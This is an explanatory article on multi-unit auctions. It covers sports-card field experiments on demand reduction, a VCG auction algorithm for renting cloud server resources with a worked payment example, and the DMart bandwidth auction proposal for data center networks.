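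| Card and bidders | Format | Higher bid | Lower bid | Each bidder won one card | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal Ripken Jr., dealers | Vickrey | $49.60 | $41.77 | 23% | $72.87 |
| Cal Ripken Jr., dealers | Single price | $62.67 | $30.60 | 87% | $76.13 |
| Barry Sanders, collectors | Vickrey | $51.82 | $28.82 | 56% | $51.06 |
| Barry Sanders, collectors | Single price | $62.35 | $16.62 | 85% | $48.71 |

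As the theory predicts, people bid less for the second card when both cards sold at a single price. This often changed who got the cards. Across the 164 auctions, bidders took one card each in 65 percent of the single-price auctions and 41 percent of the Vickrey auctions. For cards worth $3, the differences between bids were small and not statistically significant, perhaps because bidders had little reason to think hard about their bids.

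The higher bids are more puzzling. An honest first bid is a dominant strategy in both formats, so the averages should have been about the same, but the single-price bids were more than $10 higher. People must have bid too much in the single-price auctions, too little in the Vickrey auctions, or both. List and Lucking-Reiley didn't know what the cards were worth to each bidder, so they couldn't tell which it was or how honest the Vickrey bids were. The effects on the higher and lower bids roughly canceled out, and revenue didn't differ significantly between the formats.

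David Porter and Roumen Vragov repeated the experiment in a laboratory, where they could assign the bidders' values. According to an earlier draft by Engelmann and Grimm (2006), Porter and Vragov found substantial dishonesty in both formats but more demand reduction with a single price.

*Demand Reduction in Multi-Unit Auctions with Varying Numbers of Bidders*, by Engelbrecht-Wiggans, List and Reiley, presents a model in which demand reduction falls as bidders are added but never disappears, although honest bidders end up earning almost as much as those who bid optimally. When the researchers auctioned dozens of Cal Ripken Jr. cards, demand reduction became much smaller and harder to detect with more bidders. The puzzling gap between the first bids also disappeared with three or five bidders.

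### Renting out a server's memory

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. *Efficient Multi-Resource, Multi-Unit VCG Auction* (Funaro, Agmon Ben-Yehuda and Schuster, 2019) notes that these companies had used auctions for nearly a decade to rent out machines they could take back at short notice. The paper describes these auctions as based on a uniform price, not on exclusion-compensation payments.

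Ginseng is a research system that works on a smaller scale, letting a running virtual machine rent more or less of a single resource for short periods. A 2014 version sold memory through an auction that Funaro and colleagues call "VCG-like". It treated memory as infinitely divisible, as Lazar and Semret had treated bandwidth. A 2016 version used the full VCG mechanism to sell space in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share.

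Memory is harder to auction than bandwidth because marginal values don't always fall. A program may run badly until it has enough memory to hold all its data, so the last gigabyte it needs can be worth far more than the first. Beyond some point, extra memory can slow a program down because clearing out unneeded data takes longer. The 2014 auction handled some of these cases by requiring marginal values to fall only most of the time. The 2016 version introduced an exact method for one resource whose total value never falls as the quantity increases. Funaro and colleagues extended that method to several resources and removed the restrictions on values.

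### How to calculate every payment without starting over

Suppose a server has four gigabytes of memory to rent to three clients. Client A gets no value from one gigabyte but a lot from two. The last two columns show the most value that clients can get by sharing each quantity:

| Gigabytes | A | B | C | A and B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
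| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 16 |

If the seller filled the highest bids for single gigabytes first, A would get nothing, because its first gigabyte is worth nothing by itself. B and C would share the memory, for a total value of 10. The best division is worth 16, and the algorithm finds it by merging clients:

1. Combine A and B into one imaginary client. For each quantity, find the best way to split it between them, and record both the split and its value. With three gigabytes, for example, A should get two and B one, for a value of 13.
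2. Combine this imaginary client with C in the same way. With four gigabytes, the pair should get three and C one, for a value of 16.
3. Use the recorded splits to work out each client's share. A gets two gigabytes, B gets one and C gets one.

To calculate the payments, the seller also needs the best total value possible without each winner. Repeating the whole process for every winner would be slow, so the algorithm merges the clients a second time in reverse order and keeps the intermediate results from both passes. To leave out one client, it merges the result for the clients earlier in the list with the result for those later.

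| Client left out | Results used | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C, from the reverse pass | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| B | A from the first pass, C from the reverse pass | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| C | A and B, from the first pass | 15 | 13 | 2 |

The saving is much larger with more clients. If 256 clients all win something, computing their payments takes about 65,000 merges in total when starting over for each one, but fewer than 800 when reusing the stored results.

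Each merge can still be slow when clients want several resources at once, such as memory, processing time and bandwidth. With four resources of 15 units each, a client could receive any of 65,536 bundles, and checking every way of splitting every bundle would take hundreds of millions of comparisons. The algorithm therefore skips splits that can't be the best:

- It skips a split if a client's last unit of some resource adds nothing to that client's value.
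- It also skips a split if one client would gain more from an extra unit than the other would lose by giving it up.

In the worst case, this doesn't help much. If two clients place the same fixed value on every unit, for example, moving a unit between them never changes the total, so almost no splits can be ruled out. The work then grows with the square of the number of bundles. Funaro and colleagues argue that such cases are unlikely in practice and that the work should usually grow only slightly faster than the number of bundles. In their tests, the average number of splits left to check for each bundle leveled off.

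### How fast is it?

With 256 clients, three or four resources and more than 60,000 possible bundles, the auction, including calculating all the payments, took less than two minutes on a single processor core. A cloud company could rerun it about every two minutes. Funaro and colleagues think it might take less than a second if clients listed values for only a few bundles, but they haven't built that version.

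They tested the program on artificial valuations. To make the amounts more realistic, they used data on what Microsoft's cloud customers had rented and assumed that each customer valued its machines at no less than their price. The results matched those of an older method by Maillé and Tuffin for one resource with falling marginal values, and those of an exhaustive search for several resources. These tests are good evidence that the program is fast and correct, but they don't show how real clients would bid.

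Funaro and colleagues also tried auctioning each resource separately. This lost more than 60 percent of the possible value on average with two resources, and even more with additional ones. The size of the loss depends heavily on their assumptions. They calculated a bundle's value by multiplying the scores for each resource together, so a client that won plenty of memory but little processing time got little value. Each client also split its money equally between the auctions, although a real client might have put more into the resource it needed most.

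### A proposal for data center networks

Data centers must also divide the capacity of the links between their servers. According to Narang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Your Own Objective*, most working networks still split it equally among data transfers, sometimes with rough priorities. They propose DMart, a system that repeats the auction for each link about as often as a message can cross the network and return.

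The PSP auction divides bandwidth according to what different amounts are worth to each buyer, while DMart uses bids to decide which transfer goes next. If one transfer bids 30 for a link and another bids 10, the first uses the link for one round and pays 10. A transfer can raise its bid as its deadline approaches. It submits the same bid to every link on its route, as buyers do in Lazar and Semret's network auction, and sends data only if it wins every link.

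If a transfer wins one link but loses the next, the first link would be idle, so the switch that runs the first link's auction temporarily accepts an additional winner.

Narang and colleagues have tested DMart only in simulations, although these model individual packets of data. With DMart, transfers missed half as many deadlines as with pFabric, an existing system that favors short transfers. Groups of related transfers finished 1.6 times as fast as with Sincronia, another existing system. Short transfers took at most about 5 percent longer than with the best alternative.

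Charging the second-highest bid doesn't guarantee that honest bidding is the best strategy when the auction repeats so often. An application with a non-urgent transfer could bid high early on, so that rivals miss their deadlines and give up, and then use the link at a low price. To make this harder, DMart shows bidders only a rough summary of prices across the whole network and doesn't bill for a transfer until it has finished. It also supplies software that bids on an application's behalf. But the argument that bidding will settle down depends on the assumption that everyone takes part honestly.
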